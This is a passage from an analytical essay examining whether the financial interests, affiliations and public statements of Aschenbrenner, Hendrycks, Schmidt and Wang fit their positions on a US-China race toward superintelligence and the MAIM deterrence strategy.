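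The July losses are more relevant to how well Aschenbrenner judges risk than to when superintelligence will arrive, which they barely help predict. He was right about the boom, but he left himself open to opponents who could see his position and gain by attacking it. His critics think he makes a similar mistake about China, although one bad month in the stock market is weak evidence about foreign policy.

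By November Aschenbrenner was discussing a return to borrowing, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which relays a report in the *Financial Times*. At the time, the fund managed more than $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion. When the fund nearly collapsed, he was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These connections don't all give him a reason to favor racing, since Amodei was by then asking the industry to slow down.

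### Hendrycks and the companies he advised

The Center for AI Safety became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. TIME counted more than 500 prominent academics and industry leaders among the signatories, including, according to VentureBeat, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no policy recommendations, so its signatories could later give opposite advice about China.

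Hendrycks was much more worried than most advocates of racing. In March 2025 he told Frazier and colleagues that he put the chance of a catastrophe, or some other extremely bad outcome for everyone, at about 50 percent, down from 80 percent some years earlier. That belief would give him a clear reason to oppose a race whether or not he had any investments.

His organization, the Center for AI Safety, also had an interest in people taking such dangers seriously. When he became an adviser to Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2023, the center was getting over 90 percent of its funding through Open Philanthropy, a nonprofit close to the effective altruism movement. VentureBeat reported that many in the movement regarded catastrophe from AI as humanity's main concern.

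SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) lists Hendrycks's xAI salary as a symbolic one dollar, with no shares. He also advised Scale AI, his co-author Wang's company, according to ChinaTalk's *Is there a stable state the US and China can hope for*.

In 2024 Hendrycks faced a more direct charge of self-interest, while California was considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. He supported the bill and owned part of Gray Swan, a company that makes tools for auditing AI models. According to Fortune (2024), critics claimed that the bill would have required companies to use such tools. Gray Swan replied that it was not a compliance auditor and that its business didn't depend on the bill. It announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Giving up the stake removed the financial motive, though he could still want the company to succeed.

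His work for xAI is in tension with a paper that warns against a race to superintelligence, since the company competes to build the most capable models. His view that competition dictates what companies do partly resolves this tension. He told Frazier and colleagues that people who want to reduce the danger should therefore put pressure on their governments. If so, advising xAI does little to speed up the race, but it would also do little for safety, because he thought that lobbying companies might at best get them to spend one percent more of their budgets on it.

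Hendrycks later focused more on the people inside AI companies. In *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), published in September, he warned that utilitarians at these companies "might risk human extinction" to fill the universe with blissful AI systems. (Utilitarians judge actions by how much happiness they produce.) According to *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, he also blamed, to a lesser extent, accelerationism, the belief that technology should advance as fast as possible.

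Eighteen months earlier he had said that the personalities of AI executives were interesting but made little difference. Both claims can be true if competition determines how fast a company moves but leaves it some choice about how much control people keep. But if personal values matter as much as his 2026 essay implies, threats between governments address only part of the danger. A company's staff could still decide to give up human control while its government tried to avoid a race.

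### Schmidt's record on competition with China

Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission's final report, from March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade and called for much more public spending and faster military adoption. Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first funding round that year and later founded a company that builds military drones.

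This record fits the part of *Superintelligence Strategy* on competitiveness, which recommends drones and AI for the military. It is reasonable to think Schmidt would profit from that advice. His investments make the deterrence part harder to explain, because an investor in a leading AI company stands to lose money if foreign governments sabotage the most advanced projects.

His later statements are also fairly consistent with the paper. In August 2025 he and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI, and that the United States could fall behind China by neglecting the technology it already had. He still wanted the United States to beat China at putting AI to use. Someone with this view can oppose a crash program for superintelligence and be just as concerned about China.

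### Wang's "AI war"

Alexandr Wang seems to contradict himself more than the others do. On January 21, 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, he told the president in a full-page *Washington Post* advertisement, "America must win the AI war." Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, quotes him as adding, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal." About six weeks later, Wang put his name to a paper arguing that a bid for dominance in superintelligence would provoke sabotage.

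The full letter, which Scale AI published, is milder than the advertisement. Wang asked the government to:

- move its AI spending toward computing power and data, and spend more than China on putting AI to use;
- review regulations that might hold back an AI workforce;
- make every federal agency ready to use AI by 2027;
- adopt an energy plan to make American power the cheapest in the world;
- test frontier models and regulate AI according to its uses.

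Wang never mentioned AGI, superintelligence or a decisive advantage over China. A country could follow all five of his recommendations and still agree not to let AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks made the same distinction between ordinary competition and a race to superintelligence for Frazier and colleagues. On this reading, Wang wanted the United States to win an economic and military competition but opposed a bid for monopoly because it could start a war.

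The other reading takes the word "war" more seriously. Wang told Albergotti that a country's computing power will be directly related to how strong its AI is. If so, the chips and power plants he wanted would also bring the United States closer to superintelligence, whatever their intended use. Chinese officials who read that American leadership mattered more than safety would have little reason to expect the United States to stop just short of superintelligence, but the paper's argument depends on their believing that it would.

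The consistent reading fits Wang's letter better, but his next job is harder to reconcile with the paper. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI for about $14 billion, and Wang left to lead Meta's new superintelligence effort. A company's project raises some of the same concerns as a national bid for monopoly, even if the company sells a product to billions of people instead of building a secret weapon. A government could take over a successful company, a foreign spy would see the same chips and researchers in either case, and the danger of losing control doesn't depend on who owns the laboratory.

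Wang could have led such an effort and still observed the paper's limit by keeping people in charge of the research, so his move to Meta doesn't prove that he abandoned the paper's position. But within about three months of warning governments about a race, he was helping a company compete in one.

### How firm the agreement was

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang all signed the paper, but Hendrycks did most of the public work of defending MAIM. Schmidt joined him for the essay in TIME, but Wang did not, and neither of them signed the detailed defense that Hendrycks and Khoja published in September 2025. Co-authors often leave this work to one person, so this doesn't prove that they disagreed. But a reader can't assume that Schmidt and Wang would accept everything Hendrycks later said about red lines or earlier limits on chips.

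The word "leadership" also allowed people with different aims to support the paper. Leadership can mean having the strongest industry or reaching superintelligence before China. The paper accepts the first and rejects the second, but an official who heard only the word might support either. The CAIS Action Fund urged policymakers to adopt the strategy partly "to ensure U.S. leadership". In May 2025 Wang spoke at an event held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published it as *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025).

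The authors' beliefs, especially about whether people could keep control of superintelligence, explain their disagreement better than their financial interests do. Schmidt invested in Anthropic, and so did Aschenbrenner's fund, yet the two men gave opposite advice about a national race. Wang's company had sold data to most of the leading American laboratories, and he could have profited from the crash program he criticized.

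An author's interests matter most where readers have to trust the author's judgment. Aschenbrenner's expectation that AGI could arrive by 2027 and Hendrycks's 50 percent figure are both partly judgments, so it is reasonable to ask what each man had to gain from being believed. Readers can judge on the merits whether satellites can see a datacenter, or whether China would have time to stop an American recursion, whatever shares the authors own.

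### Who gains from talk of a race

Some critics argue more broadly that the AI industry talks about China to protect itself from its own government. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) argues that the idea of a new Cold War with China shields Silicon Valley from democratic control, and calls Aschenbrenner's essays a foundational text of the industry's growing support for that idea. It describes an August 2026 essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that obstacles to building datacenters and power supplies endanger America's lead over China, an argument that would make a town that objected to a datacenter seem to be helping Beijing.

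Wang's letter combined a patriotic argument with a sales pitch. He wanted the government to spend 30 percent of its AI investment on data, which his company, Scale AI, sold. By his account, computing power and data together then got only 10 percent, so his proposal would have more than tripled data's share. He also mentioned Scale AI's work for the Defense Department and offered the company as a partner. Albergotti thought it would be a "huge mistake" to dismiss the letter as self-interested hype, because the United States could suffer if it underestimated AI.

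The industry didn't invent the rivalry with China, and some companies have lost money because of it. Jacobin recounts that technology companies worried when the first Trump administration blacklisted Chinese firms, and that some chipmakers lobbied hard against President Biden's export controls. An AI developer may want China to have fewer chips, while a chipmaker wants to sell them there. Companies therefore have different interests in how Washington treats China, although most would like cheaper electricity and fewer rules.

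Even some critics of the race story accept that competition with China limits what the United States can do. Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, but agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues. He wants democracies to stay strong enough to deter attacks and defend themselves. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts treat the race as real and warn that it could drive humanity "off a cliff". They see the rivalry as a reason for the two governments to build trust, an argument that is of little use to a company that wants looser rules.

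Even if the United States and China are real rivals, China may not be racing toward superintelligence, and some policies described as helping America win may not help. Faster permits for power plants might strengthen the country even if they also enrich Meta. Exempting companies from safety tests would save them money too, but it would add almost nothing to the American lead if the tests are as quick as Hendrycks thinks.
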